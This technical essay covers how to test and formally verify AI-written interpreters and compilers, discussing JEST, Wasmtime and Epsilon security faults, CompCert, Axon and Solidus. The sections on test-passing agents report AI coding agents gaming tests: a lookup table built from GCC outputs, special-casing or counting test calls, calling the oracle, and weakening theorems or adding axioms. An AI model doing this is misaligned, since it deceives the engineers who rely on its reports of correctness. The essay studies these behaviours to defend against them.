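If the semantics and one interpreter disagree, established engines can help decide between them. *JEST* (Park, An and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea for JavaScript under the name N+1-version differential testing. The N versions are engines, and the extra one is an executable form of ECMAScript, the language's official specification, which a tool extracts from the specification's text.

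JEST generates programs, runs them on the executable specification, and turns the final values into assertions. It then runs these tests on four engines: V8, GraalJS, QuickJS and Moddable XS. It treats a failure on most engines as a likely bug in the specification, and a failure on only a few as a likely bug in those engines. JEST found 44 engine bugs and 27 bugs in the 2020 edition of ECMAScript using about 1,700 programs.

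One of the specification bugs involved comparing a number with an object. JavaScript first converts the object to a simple value. This can run the object's own code, which can throw an exception. In the ECMAScript specification, a question mark before an operation means that its exceptions should be passed on, but two steps of the comparison lacked one. Read literally, those steps discarded the exception, and the comparison returned `false`. The engines threw the exception, so they failed the test. JEST could identify the two steps because most tests that used them failed on most engines.

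An AI-written interpreter that followed the 2020 text literally would have returned `false` too. Checked only against a semantics extracted from that text, it would have passed. The other engines are what exposed the mistake, so it is worth running them on a sample of the programs where the interpreter and the semantics agree:

| Interpreter | Semantics | Most engines | First suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
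| 16 | 17 | 17 | The interpreter |
| 17 | 16 | 17 | The semantics |
| 16 | 16 | 17 | A misreading shared by the interpreter and the semantics |
| 17 | 16 | 16 | The interpreter, or a mistake shared by the others |
| 17 | 17 | No majority | An ambiguity in the standard |

These are only suspicions, since a majority can be wrong. Engines may share code, as the five modes of WAMR did when they all accepted the same invalid program. Most engines may also be out of date. If a new edition of a standard changes a result and only one of four engines implements the change, JEST's rule would attribute the bug to the standard instead of the three outdated engines.

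In such cases someone has to read the standard and, if it is unclear, ask its maintainers, who may side with the engines. Park and colleagues point out that JavaScript's specification and its engines change together, and that Solidity's developers sometimes revise the specification to match the compiler. An interpreter that was wrong under the old text can become correct without a change to its code.

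## What errors remain in an interpreter that passes?

Even if the semantics is right and an interpreter agrees with it on every program tested, the interpreter may still contain errors that none of those programs triggered, and errors in parts of a run that the harness doesn't compare. In spring 2026, the developers of two well-tested WebAssembly runtimes reported that AI tools had found both kinds of error. They don't describe either runtime as AI-written, but the same errors could survive the same tests in generated code.

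### Epsilon and Wasmtime

Epsilon is a WebAssembly interpreter of about 11,000 lines in Go. In *All the bugs they found*, ziggy42 (2026) describes writing it the year before and testing it extensively with the official suite. AI agents then found more than 20 vulnerabilities. Most let a hostile program crash the runtime, for example while Epsilon was parsing or validating the program. Some were design mistakes in the interface for host programs. A few let one module access another module's private state, which WebAssembly is supposed to prevent.

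Wasmtime has had far more scrutiny, including fuzzing against the verified oracle WasmRef-Isabelle. Its developers still released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, two critical, on 9 April 2026. According to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the team found 11 with language-model tools in a three-week search, and a user found the other in ordinary use. The project had published a third as many advisories in all of 2025. The search found nothing new after its second week, which may reflect the limits of the tools as much as the state of the code. Three weeks later, Crichton's *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (2026) announced another round of fixes, all for faults of moderate severity or lower.

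The table groups the 11 faults by whether a comparison with a WebAssembly semantics could have exposed them, judging from their published titles and descriptions. Winch and Cranelift are Wasmtime's two compilers. The Component Model is a separate layer that lets WebAssembly programs written in different languages exchange strings and other values.

| Fault | Number | Could a semantics have exposed it? |
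|---|---|---|
| `table.grow` and `table.fill` in Winch | 2 | Yes, if it covers version 2.0 |
| 64-bit memories in Cranelift, 64-bit tables in Winch | 2 | Yes, if it covers version 3.0 |
| Memory access outside the sandbox in Winch | 1 | Yes, on a program that triggers it |
| Data leaking between programs through reused memory | 1 | Yes, if the harness runs several programs in a row |
| Load outside the sandbox for `f64x2.splat` in Cranelift | 1 | Only when it causes a crash |
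| Strings and flags in the Component Model | 4 | No, the core language doesn't include them |

### Rare triggers and missing features

Epsilon stores a reference to a function as a number, with −1 for null and 0 for the first function the runtime loaded. A variable that holds a reference should start out as null, but Epsilon set every new variable to 0. A call through an unset variable therefore ran the first function instead of trapping, even if that function was private to another module.

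A much simpler program would also have exposed the mistake:

```
(local $f funcref)     declare a variable and never set it
local.get $f           push its value
ref.is_null            push 1 if the value is null, otherwise 0
```

The correct result is 1, but Epsilon would have returned 0 because it had stored 0 instead of −1. A reader of ziggy42's post suggested that the official suite may lack a test for the faulty call. A semantics could have supplied the right answer, but WasmRef-Isabelle doesn't cover reference types, so the tester would have needed the slower WasmCert-Isabelle interpreter for version 2.0.

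The verified oracle was also of limited use to Wasmtime because the link between them switched off the 64-bit extension and reference types, which include `table.grow` and `table.fill`. Four of the seven faults in the core language involve these features, so the comparison could never have found them. No verified oracle covers garbage collection either. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a wrong equality check that could make the compiler delete the code that initializes a garbage-collected object still in use. Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had already fuzzed that code extensively.

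Other faults depend on the machine and its settings. Julia's *Wasmtime*, an entry in the language's security database, lists three conditions for the critical fault in Cranelift: a 64-bit ARM processor, a program with a 64-bit memory, and a host that has switched off Wasmtime's default protections against Spectre, an attack that exploits how processors guess ahead. A fuzzer on an ordinary PC could miss this fault however many programs it generated.

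Wasmtime has no continuous fuzzing on ARM because the Google service it relies on has no ARM machines. The Bytecode Alliance doesn't know whether fuzzing there would have found the ARM faults. The critical fault was in compiler rules that researchers had formally verified, but it was introduced in version 32 of Wasmtime, and nobody had updated their model for that version. Once the developers updated the model, the verification flagged the fault.

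### Programs that should fail

The toy interpreter in Go has a fault that none of the earlier tests covered. On the program `const 5, add`, it takes 5 off the stack and then tries to take a second number when the stack is empty. This causes a panic, an internal Go error that normally ends the whole process, including any application that contains the interpreter. None of the toy machine's rules applies to this case, but WebAssembly's validation would reject such a program.

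A harness can treat the rejection of an invalid program as one more result to compare. Generators like wasm-smith are designed to produce valid programs, so the invalid ones have to come from another source. The harness also has to distinguish an orderly rejection from a panic. If it records both as "failed", a runtime that panics on every invalid program will appear to agree with an oracle that rejects them.

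Crashes during parsing and validation, which made up much of Epsilon's list, don't really need a semantic oracle. Any fuzzer that feeds a runtime broken files will detect a panic. The semantics matters when a runtime accepts a program it should reject, as seems to have happened in another of Epsilon's sandbox escapes. ziggy42 attributes it to two separate bugs. The program passes a number into a block, drops it there, and then takes a function reference from the stack outside the block. WebAssembly's validation rules don't let a block reach values outside it this way. Epsilon doesn't check types while a program runs, so it depends entirely on its validator to reject such programs. A tester could have found the mistake by generating invalid programs and checking only whether Epsilon rejected them, without running any.

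Wasmtime's three string faults also came from inputs that it had to reject carefully. Its developers had fuzzed passing valid strings between components, but not invalid ones. The Bytecode Alliance thinks a fuzzer for invalid strings could conceivably have found all three faults. The team plans to look for ways to check that invalid programs trap as required, but expects this to be difficult because it has always been much harder than checking valid programs.

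### Errors outside the comparison

A semantics of core WebAssembly has no rules for the Component Model, or for the interface that Epsilon offers to programs written in Go, so the oracle can't produce expected results for tests of either one. An application that embeds an AI-written interpreter relies on such an interface at every call. Even if the interpreter never diverges from the semantics, the interface has to be formally defined as well or tested by other means.

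The comparison also misses faults in how a runtime handles resource exhaustion. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* describes another Wasmtime fault from 2026, in which a program that asked for an extremely large table made the runtime panic. Any engine may refuse such a request, and the oracle would probably fail on it too. A harness that discards these programs, as Wasmtime's fuzzer does, therefore misses such faults. The tester can check without an oracle whether the runtime refuses the request cleanly or crashes the host application.

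ziggy42, in *Epsilon*, documents an optional fuel limit that stops endless loops. It presumably does nothing about a file that takes very long to parse, because parsing comes before the first instruction.

Comparing results with a formal semantics reveals a memory error only if the error changes a result or crashes the runtime. The instruction `f64x2.splat` copies one floating-point number into both halves of a vector. Wasmtime sometimes crashed when running it. At other times it read memory outside the sandbox but ignored what it had read, so the result was correct and the comparison would have missed the bug. Keeter's uxn interpreter had a similar bug that only a memory checker reported.

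A memory checker would have missed Epsilon's null-reference error. Because 0 was a valid index in the list of functions, Epsilon called the wrong function without making an invalid memory access. Go's memory protections failed to catch the error for the same reason.

The remaining errors matter more if users will run programs from strangers. The 3/n bound on the failure rate applies to programs drawn at random from one generator, but an attacker can search for programs that fail. Even if only one program in 10 billion breaks the sandbox, an attacker needs to find just one, and AI agents have evidently made that search easier.

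### When an AI writes code to pass the tests

An AI that writes code from test results gets no feedback on errors the tests don't cover. Cloudflare's vinext, a replacement for the web framework Next.js, is an example from outside interpreters. One engineer used AI to write it in about a week, with functional tests as feedback. Pedhapati and Jaiswal, who sell security tools, report in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext* that their company's tool produced 45 findings, 24 of which they confirmed by hand. The case shows how little functional tests can reveal about security, but not that AI-written code is worse, since they say that first versions written by people are just as fragile.

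An AI author can also make the score misleading by writing code that recognizes a known test program and returns the expected answer. An interpreter for the toy machine could report a trap whenever the input is program B, even though its division code is still wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "visible-test overfitting". It calls changing the tests or their expected outputs "test-oracle tampering", which for a semantic oracle would include editing its rules.

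A submission could also call the oracle. If the interpreter can reach the executable semantics during grading, it can forward each program to it and return the result. It would then agree with the semantics on every program, including those written after the model finished its work.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 systems, including a C compiler and a database. In one run on the C compiler, OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, the real compiler on the machine, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The finished program looked up its input in that table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

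Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The program managing the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, which was the table.

### How often coding agents exploit tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models break instructions to pass tests. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, if the description required f(2) to be 4, a test might require 5. They told the models to follow the description and not to change the tests, so any model that passed must have broken the instructions.

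The results for GPT-5 varied enormously with the task and the instructions:

| Tasks | Condition | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to real software projects | One wrong expected value | 76% |
| Repairs to real software projects | Two contradictory tests | 54% |
| Repairs to real software projects | Two contradictory tests, with the option to stop and ask for a human | 9% |
| Short programming problems | One wrong expected value | 2.9% |
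| Short programming problems | Two contradictory tests, loose instructions | 92% |
| Short programming problems | Two contradictory tests, strict instructions | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the repair tasks with contradictory tests, and the option to stop reduced its cheating much less than it reduced GPT-5's. Averaged over all the models, allowing resubmission after a failure raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

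The experiment tested 2025 models, and its rates don't directly measure how often a model would cheat when the tests are right. They are more relevant when the oracle is wrong. If the toy semantics lacks the rule for overflow, its tests contradict the description, and a model that follows the description will fail program B. Many of the models in this experiment would probably have changed the interpreter to match the tests, leaving the missing rule undiscovered. Giving models a way to report suspicious tests therefore helps find errors in the semantics as well as prevent cheating.

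SpecBench's tasks are closer to writing an interpreter. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the description already requires. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but those that used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests. The largest gaps grew with the size of the task. Among systems whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points, while above 25,000 lines it reached 100. Size is only a rough guide, however, because some small tasks involve difficult interactions between features and some large ones split easily into separate parts.

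Most of this gap, which Zhao and colleagues call "reward hacking", came from unintentional flaws. Deliberate tricks like the lookup table were rare. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups couldn't share information within one query. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a related study, warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking.

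The distinction hardly matters for a grade, because the interpreter is wrong on those programs either way, but it does matter for the repair. Code that fails to combine features needs a better design, whereas a lookup table needs replacing and would also give the engineer reason to distrust everything else the agent wrote.

### Programs for the final grade

Held-out programs expose a lookup table because it has no entries for them. With an executable semantics, the tester can generate them after the model has submitted its code, and can also test suspected special cases easily. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, searches submitted code for values copied from the tests and suggests changing a suspicious input slightly. Program B could become:

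```
const −2147483646, const −2, add, const −1, div
```

The sum is still −2³¹, so the program should still trap. An interpreter that merely recognizes program B will return a number.

A small held-out test set can easily miss such errors. *EvilGenie* (2025) hides 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. An interpreter that fails 5% of programs would pass ten random ones about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). According to Zhao and colleagues, EvilGenie's results showed that language models acting as judges detected cheating better than the held-out tests did. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, however, such judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems and only 42% to 65% on the repair tasks.

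More programs from the same generator help less than one might expect, because the model has already repaired the errors that this generator exposes most often. Suppose an error shows up in one in a million programs from the feedback generator, but in one in a hundred from a second generator that uses the affected feature more often:

| Programs | Chance that none of them exposes the error |
|---|---|
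| 100,000 used for feedback | 90% |
| 100,000 new ones from the same generator | 90% |
| 1,000 from the second generator | 1 in 23,000 |

The grade should come partly from programs unlike those used for feedback. If the feedback comes from random straight-line programs, the grade could come from fragments of real software, or from programs that combine references, loops and vectors. But nobody knows in advance which kind of program will expose the remaining errors. The second generator in the table works only because it happens to favour the right feature.

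The tester could instead give the model these combined programs as feedback, but Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they added tests of combined features to the visible tests. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. The tester would also still need a different set of programs for grading.

Hiding all the tests from the model is too drastic for most purposes. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, it reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks and stopped them from tampering with the tests, but it did not stop them from writing code that special-cased the tests.

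### Keeping the submission away from the oracle

Testing on new programs does not stop a submission from calling the oracle. The harness has to run the interpreter in a sandbox that has no network connection and contains only the interpreter, the test program and its input, then compare the results outside the sandbox. The sandbox should also contain no other WebAssembly engine, since an established one would run nearly every test correctly.

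Some models in Zhong and colleagues' experiment wrote code that counted how often the tests had called it and changed its answer based on the count. Starting a new process for every program prevents this, but it also hides faults like Wasmtime's leak of data from one program to the next, which appear only when one process runs several programs. A tester can run most programs in new processes and a smaller number in long random sequences within one process, and compare each result with what the oracle gives for that program on its own.

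Even a perfect sandbox can't stop a model from building an oracle into its submission, either by including a public WebAssembly engine or by reproducing large parts of one from memory. Searching the submission for known libraries and unusually large blocks of data will catch careless copies, but not a translation into another programming language.

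## What does a proof against the same semantics add, and what does it leave out?

Hidden tests and a sealed sandbox make cheating harder, but the grade still covers only the test programs. A machine-checked proof can cover every program in the language. It relies on the same formal semantics as the tests, though, so a mistake in the semantics affects both. The proof's value also depends on what its theorem states, because even a long proof can establish almost nothing if the theorem is weak.

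### Soundness and completeness

A grader would want a theorem with two halves. Soundness means that the semantics allows every result the interpreter returns. Completeness means that the interpreter returns a result whenever the semantics has one. (Earlier these words described oracles. Here they describe the interpreter.)

The toy machine has only three instructions, so its interpreter fits in a few lines. The function `run` takes a program and a stack:

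```
run((), s)                = s
run((const n, p), s)      = run(p, (s, n))
run((add, p), (s, a, b))  = run(p, (s, wrap(a + b)))
run((div, p), (s, a, b))  = trap                        if b = 0, or if a = −2³¹ and b = −1
run((div, p), (s, a, b))  = run(p, (s, trunc(a / b)))   otherwise
run(anything else)        = crash
```

Let r stand for a result, which is either a trap or the stack that remains when the program has finished. A crash doesn't count as a result. The theorem is then:

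```
soundness:     if run(p, s) = r,   then ⟨ s | p ⟩ →* r
completeness:  if ⟨ s | p ⟩ →* r,  then run(p, s) = r
```

The proof goes by induction on the length of the program. It assumes that the theorem holds for all shorter programs, whatever is on the stack, and extends it by one instruction. For `add`, the shorter program is p, the part that comes after it. Soundness takes five steps:

```
1  Suppose run((add, p), (s, a, b)) = r.
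2  Then run(p, (s, wrap(a + b))) = r              by the definition of run
3  So ⟨ s, wrap(a + b) | p ⟩ →* r                 because p is shorter
4  ⟨ s, a, b | add, p ⟩ → ⟨ s, wrap(a + b) | p ⟩    by the (add) rule
5  So ⟨ s, a, b | add, p ⟩ →* r                   by joining 4 and 3
```

The proof of completeness uses the same steps in the opposite direction. Only the (add) rule fits this state, so any run that ends in r must begin with that rule and then lead from ⟨ s, wrap(a + b) | p ⟩ to r. Since p is shorter, run(p, (s, wrap(a + b))) = r by induction, and by definition `run` returns r for the whole program too. If the stack has fewer than two numbers, `run` crashes and no rule applies, so there is nothing to prove in either direction.

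These steps don't depend on the particular values of a and b, so they cover all 2⁶⁴ pairs at once. The case for `div` needs more care because the proof must handle each case in the rules separately. A proof for the faulty Go interpreter would fail at the overflow case.

WasmRef-Isabelle's proof covers only soundness, which is a weak guarantee on its own. An interpreter that refuses everything satisfies it:

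```
refuse(p, s) = crash
```

`refuse` isn't complete, because the program `const 1` has a result that `refuse` doesn't return. In Spec Hunt, Robinson's coverage gaps and soundness gaps are the corresponding failures in tests.

### Programs that fail or never end

Every program for the toy machine ends, but most real languages have loops. Broekhoff and Krebbers (2025), in *Verified Interpreters for Dynamic Languages with Applications to the Nix Expression Language*, handle this for Nix, a language used to manage software packages. They wrote their interpreter and proofs by hand in Rocq. Like Watt's interpreter, theirs runs on a limited supply of fuel, and the theorem has three parts:

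| Program | Under the rules | In the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Ends normally | Reaches a value | Returns that value for some amount of fuel |
| Fails | Gets stuck | Returns an error for some amount of fuel |
| Never ends | Can always take another step | Runs out of fuel for every amount |

Each row holds in both directions, so the theorem includes both soundness and completeness. No test could establish the last row, because every test must end after a finite time.

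Nix also has programs whose behaviour depends on the order of evaluation. Its `deepSeq` operation evaluates every entry in a collection, so if one entry loops forever and another fails, the program hangs or reports an error depending on which is evaluated first. Broekhoff and Krebbers fixed an order in the semantics. They note that leaving the order open would have given a weaker theorem, since the interpreter has to pick one. The same difficulty would arise for C, where an interpreter that returns one number can't return both 4 and 7. Completeness for C would therefore have to mean returning at least one allowed result.

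AI agents have proved a theorem of this kind for an interpreter they wrote themselves. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten Claude agents built Radix, a small language inside Lean, over one weekend. Radix has loops, functions, arrays, and memory that programs allocate and free. The agents produced about 7,400 lines of Lean with 52 theorems and no unproved steps, and de Moura wrote none of the code. One theorem states that whenever the rules give a program a result, the interpreter returns it for some amount of fuel, and another states that the rules allow any result the interpreter returns.

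This is impressive for a weekend, but it is easier than proving an interpreter correct for an existing language. Radix was new, so its semantics could not contradict an official standard or millions of existing programs, and the agents could choose rules that suited the proof. An engineer who wanted a WebAssembly interpreter would have to prove the same theorem about rules someone else had written.

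Radix's theorem is also weaker than the one for Nix. Radix's rules are big-step, so a program that reads outside an array has no outcome, just like one that loops forever. Soundness guarantees that the interpreter won't return a normal result for either program, but not that it will report an error for the bad array access. Running out of fuel every time would also satisfy the theorem.

### What random testing found in a verified compiler

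Most evidence about how reliable such proofs are in practice comes from compilers. A compiler translates a program instead of running it, so its correctness theorem needs two semantics, one for the source language and one for the processor. Soundness means the translated program does only what the original could do.

CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C, has such a proof. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested it along with ten other compilers. The paper's generator, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have a single meaning. The programs must avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and their results must not depend on 52 kinds of choice that the C standard leaves to the compiler. Each program prints a checksum of its global variables, and the harness compares the checksums from different compilers.

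Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. That included CompCert, where one of the mistranslated functions was very short:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The function should return 1, because `1 && x` is always 0 or 1 and −1 is less than both. CompCert's version returned 0 because it used an unsigned 32-bit comparison instead of a signed one, which converted −1 to 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to include these conversions.

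Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction that moved the stack pointer by −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a number below −32,768. The model didn't include this limit. CompCert's developers had correctly assumed that the assembler, the program that turns the instructions into machine code, would reject out-of-range numbers. The researchers also found a few crashes, which a soundness theorem doesn't rule out.

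Csmith found no wrong translations in the middle stage of CompCert, where the proof covers the optimizations. Every other compiler tested had bugs in that stage. By early 2011, after about six processor-years of testing, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find a wrong translation. I think it would be hard to get this result by testing and repair alone. The result is limited, though, because Csmith generated no programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory.

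### Axon

Humans wrote CompCert and its proofs, but Claude Code wrote all the code and proofs for Axon, a more recent compiler. Axon offers the best direct comparison of tests and proofs on AI-written language software. It compiles a simple language modelled on Fortran to 64-bit ARM instructions. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, Rinard (2026) describes supervising the work over 34 days.

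Axon's main theorems are close to what a grader would want. If the compiled program halts, fails or runs forever, the source program can do the same. When both halt, their variables and arrays have the same final values. A separate totality theorem guarantees that every well-formed source program compiles. Rinard added it to rule out a compiler that satisfies the other theorems by rejecting every program, the compiler's version of `refuse`.

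Rinard reports three errors that tests exposed and three that came up during proof attempts:

| Error | Exposed by |
|---|---|
| The remainder operator overwrote one of its operands before it had finished with it | Test |
| The array bounds check branched on the wrong value | Test |
| The compiler stored values in x18, a register that macOS reserves | Test |
| It generated no code for copying a floating-point variable from the stack to a register | Proof attempt |
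| It skipped boolean expressions when collecting the variables that needed storage | Proof attempt |
| An integer and a boolean with different names could occupy the same machine register | Proof attempt |

The errors with the remainder and the bounds check would have blocked the proof eventually, but the tests found them sooner and with less effort. A complete proof could easily have missed the x18 error, because Axon's machine model describes what the processor does, and the restriction on x18 comes from the operating system. The processor treats x18 like any other register. A test program exposed the error by giving a different result from a reference version. CompCert's PowerPC model had the same kind of gap, a missing 16-bit limit.

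The proof attempts found errors that appeared only under rare combinations of conditions. For example, the missing copy mattered only when a program ran short of registers. But this doesn't show that tests would have missed these errors, because Rinard used tests only for obvious bugs and left the obscure ones to the proofs. A generator like Csmith might well have produced a program that exposed the missing copy within an hour.

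Axon checks each rewrite an optimization makes, which takes less work than proving every optimization correct. The optimizer produces a certificate with each rewritten program, and a checker, whose own correctness has a machine-checked proof, decides whether the certificate justifies the change. If it doesn't, the compiler discards the rewrite. One early optimization assumed that a variable assigned a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout, which is false if the loop assigns it several constants. The checker rejected those cases and accepted the others, so the optimization was still useful. An AI-written interpreter that rewrites programs for speed could use the same method.

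### A proof that doesn't match the hardware

Axon's arithmetic shows how a correct proof can describe a slightly different machine. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction. This fused instruction rounds once, at the end, whereas separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Here is the difference with only three significant digits:

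```
separate:  1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201, rounded to 1.02     1.02 − 1.02   = 0
fused:     1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201, not rounded yet     1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001
```

Axon's semantics and its model of the processor both define the fused instruction as a multiplication followed by an addition, with two roundings. The proof succeeds because the definitions agree, but the real processor rounds only once. A program can therefore print a different last digit from the one the semantics gives, and no proof about these two definitions could reveal the difference.

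The project also uses axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, to assume that floating-point operations in the language and on the machine are identical. This means the agent doesn't have to model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. The shortcut is reasonable for a compiler project that is not mainly about floating-point arithmetic, but would be a bad one for an interpreter whose users need exact numerical results.

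### Theorems that prove too little

Rinard found that when a proof became difficult, the agent often weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of the proof unfinished and explained why this was acceptable. Lean checks only that the proof matches the statement, so it doesn't detect that a theorem has been weakened.

The Basis experiment (March to April 2026) had several problems of this sort. Its 93,516 lines of Lean included 14 holes and 17 axioms. A hole is a step that the author has left to prove later. Lean warns about it but lets the rest of the file use the result as if it were true. A false axiom can be worse, because if it introduces a contradiction, anything can be proved.

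One of the project's correctness statements was also vacuously true, meaning that its conditions never applied. Suppose someone states this about the toy machine:

```
for every program p that passes check:  run(p, s) agrees with the rules
```

If `check` has a bug and rejects every program, the statement is true of any interpreter, including one that adds when it should divide. The proof would be short, and Lean would accept it. Running `check` on program A would quickly expose the bug.

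Basis also had a definition that ran well in tests but couldn't be used in a proof. This can easily happen by accident in Lean. Like Isabelle, Lean normally accepts only functions that provably finish, but a programmer can mark one as `partial` to skip that requirement. The function still runs as usual, but proofs can't use its definition to show how it computes its result. An interpreter for a language with loops is an obvious candidate for `partial`. An engineer who plans to prove an interpreter correct should therefore ask for a fuel limit, or some other form that Lean proofs can use, before the model writes any code.

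### Solidus and the missing half

Paradigm's Solidus project, a planned compiler for Solidity, proves one half of the theorem and tests the other. Its back end already works, translating an intermediate language called Yul into instructions for the Ethereum Virtual Machine. Paradigm said that by July 2026 the project had used more than 1,700 hours of agent time and cost about $150,000. AI models wrote all the code, and no person read it.

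The theorem guarantees that a compiled program gives the same outputs as the Yul program for every input, leaving aside gas and memory layout. It does not guarantee that the compiler accepts every valid program. Held-out tests check that, but only on a sample of programs.

This might matter in Paradigm's contest built around the compiler. According to Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler*, entrants try to reduce the gas that compiled contracts use, and an entry counts only if the frozen correctness theorem still holds. Paradigm calls such an entry "correct by construction". But an entrant could drop support for a rarely used feature without breaking the theorem, because refusing to compile a program is always sound. The private tests would catch this only if one of them used the feature. Paradigm expects that entrants will probably find ways to exploit gaps in the verification, and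 presents the contest partly as a way to discover them.

People also had to decide what the theorem should be. Nobody knew at the start exactly what the agents would be able to prove, so the statement changed, and someone had to judge whether each change kept its purpose. Paradigm reports that leaving this to the agents tended to produce drift or reward hacking. In one case the agents had spent days trying to prove that the two programs agreed in every possible state of the outside world. A person suggested proving that they agree however the outside world works, as long as the same call gets the same answer. This claim was stronger but easier to prove.

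Solidus's definitions of Yul and the Ethereum Virtual Machine are a modified copy of Nethermind's. Nethermind's *A Trustworthy Formal Model of EVM Yul in Lean* reports a near-perfect test score only for the original definitions, so anyone relying on the copy should run the tests again.

### Tests and proofs compared

| | Tests against a semantics | Proof against a semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Programs that someone ran | Every program that meets the theorem's conditions |
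| If the semantics is wrong | Correct interpreters fail on affected programs | A correct interpreter can't pass, and a wrong one may |
| Parts outside the model | Covered if the harness runs the real system | Not covered |
| Cost | Often small for a first round | Weeks of agent time for a compiler |
| Main ways to game it | Special cases, changed tests, calls to the oracle | Weaker theorems, added axioms, changed definitions |

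A proof is much better than tests at ruling out rare errors, such as the single pair of operands that breaks the Go interpreter. Tests are better at finding mismatches with the real world if their expected results come from outside the semantics. Axon's tests exposed the x18 error because they ran on a real Mac. Running them on the machine model instead would have missed the error, as the proof could have.

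Proofs now take much less human time to produce. CompCert's first version took about two person-years and 38,000 lines, according to Rinard, while an agent with one supervisor produced almost the same number of lines for Axon in 34 days. The agent had an easier task, though, because C is a far larger language than Axon's and the agent had almost certainly seen earlier verified compilers in its training data. About 31,000 of Axon's 38,188 lines are theorems and their proofs, and the agent spent the overwhelming majority of its time searching for those proofs. It added features faster than it could prove them correct, so Axon lacked a complete proof for most of the 34 days.

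Proofs also resist the tricks that work on tests. An interpreter with a lookup table for known programs can't satisfy both halves of the theorem unless it handles all other programs correctly. A model could submit a copy of the executable semantics as its interpreter, but that interpreter would be correct, though perhaps slow. The model could still cheat by changing the theorem or the semantics, so the grader should write both, keep them where the model can't edit them, and reject any proof with holes or new axioms. The Lean bug described earlier shows that a model could also exploit a bug in the proof checker. Running a second, independent checker makes this harder.

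### Interpreters in ordinary languages

Most of the AI-written interpreters scored earlier are in languages such as Go and Rust. You can't use Lean to prove anything about a Go program until someone has defined Go's semantics in Lean. An engineer can have the model rewrite the interpreter in Lean, as with Radix, but then the proof covers the rewritten version, not the original.

Ethereum's developers face this choice with interpreters written by people. *Proposal*, a 2026 post on the Ethereum Magicians forum, proposes verifying existing Rust interpreters down to the assembly code. The plan is to modify the Rust compiler so that each compilation also produces a proof that the assembly code matches the source. This is easier than proving the compiler correct for all programs, and AI would do the laborious parts of the proofs. An existing Rocq project already covers the core of Revm, one of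 the main Rust interpreters.

Their argument against starting again in Lean or Rocq is mostly practical. Ethereum would lose years of work on speed and reliability, and would probably end up with one or two verified interpreters instead of the many it has now, which would make differential testing less useful. The post was written in the spring, when they had no concrete plans beyond working on the idea over the summer, so it isn't evidence that the method works at this scale.

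### Test, prove, then test again

The experience with Axon suggests an order for combining the methods:

```
1  Test the interpreter against the executable semantics and fix what fails.
2  Prove soundness and completeness against the same semantics.
3  Test everything the proof relies on, using results from outside the project.
```

Testing comes first because trying to prove a false statement can waste days. Rinard's agent sometimes kept trying to prove things that weren't true, and made progress only after he had it change the compiler so that an easier theorem would be enough. A failing test would show in seconds that some of these statements were false. Tests can also catch a bad theorem early, for example by showing that no program meets its conditions.

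Once an interpreter has been proved sound and complete for a deterministic semantics, a failed test from the official conformance suite can no longer be due to the verified part, which matches the rules on every program. The fault has to be in the rules, in an unverified part such as the parser, or in the test. As with K, each test the interpreter passes is also some evidence for the rules, which is useful when the rules are too slow to run directly. Broekhoff and Krebbers checked their Nix semantics this way, by running their interpreter on the official Nix tests.

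For step 3, the tester should run the complete program on the real machine and concentrate on the places where the model connects to the outside world. In an interpreter, these are the parser, the result printer, number conversion and calls to the host.

### What to read in a machine-checked proof

A reader can skip the proof itself, since Lean or Rocq has checked it. The parts left to read can be short. Axon has about 200 lines of source semantics, 500 for the machine model, 650 for the parser and 580 for the code that prints the assembly. That is roughly 1,900 lines, or 5% of the project, not counting the theorem statements and the axioms. Rinard only scanned the unverified parts and judged them broadly plausible, so they have not been carefully audited.

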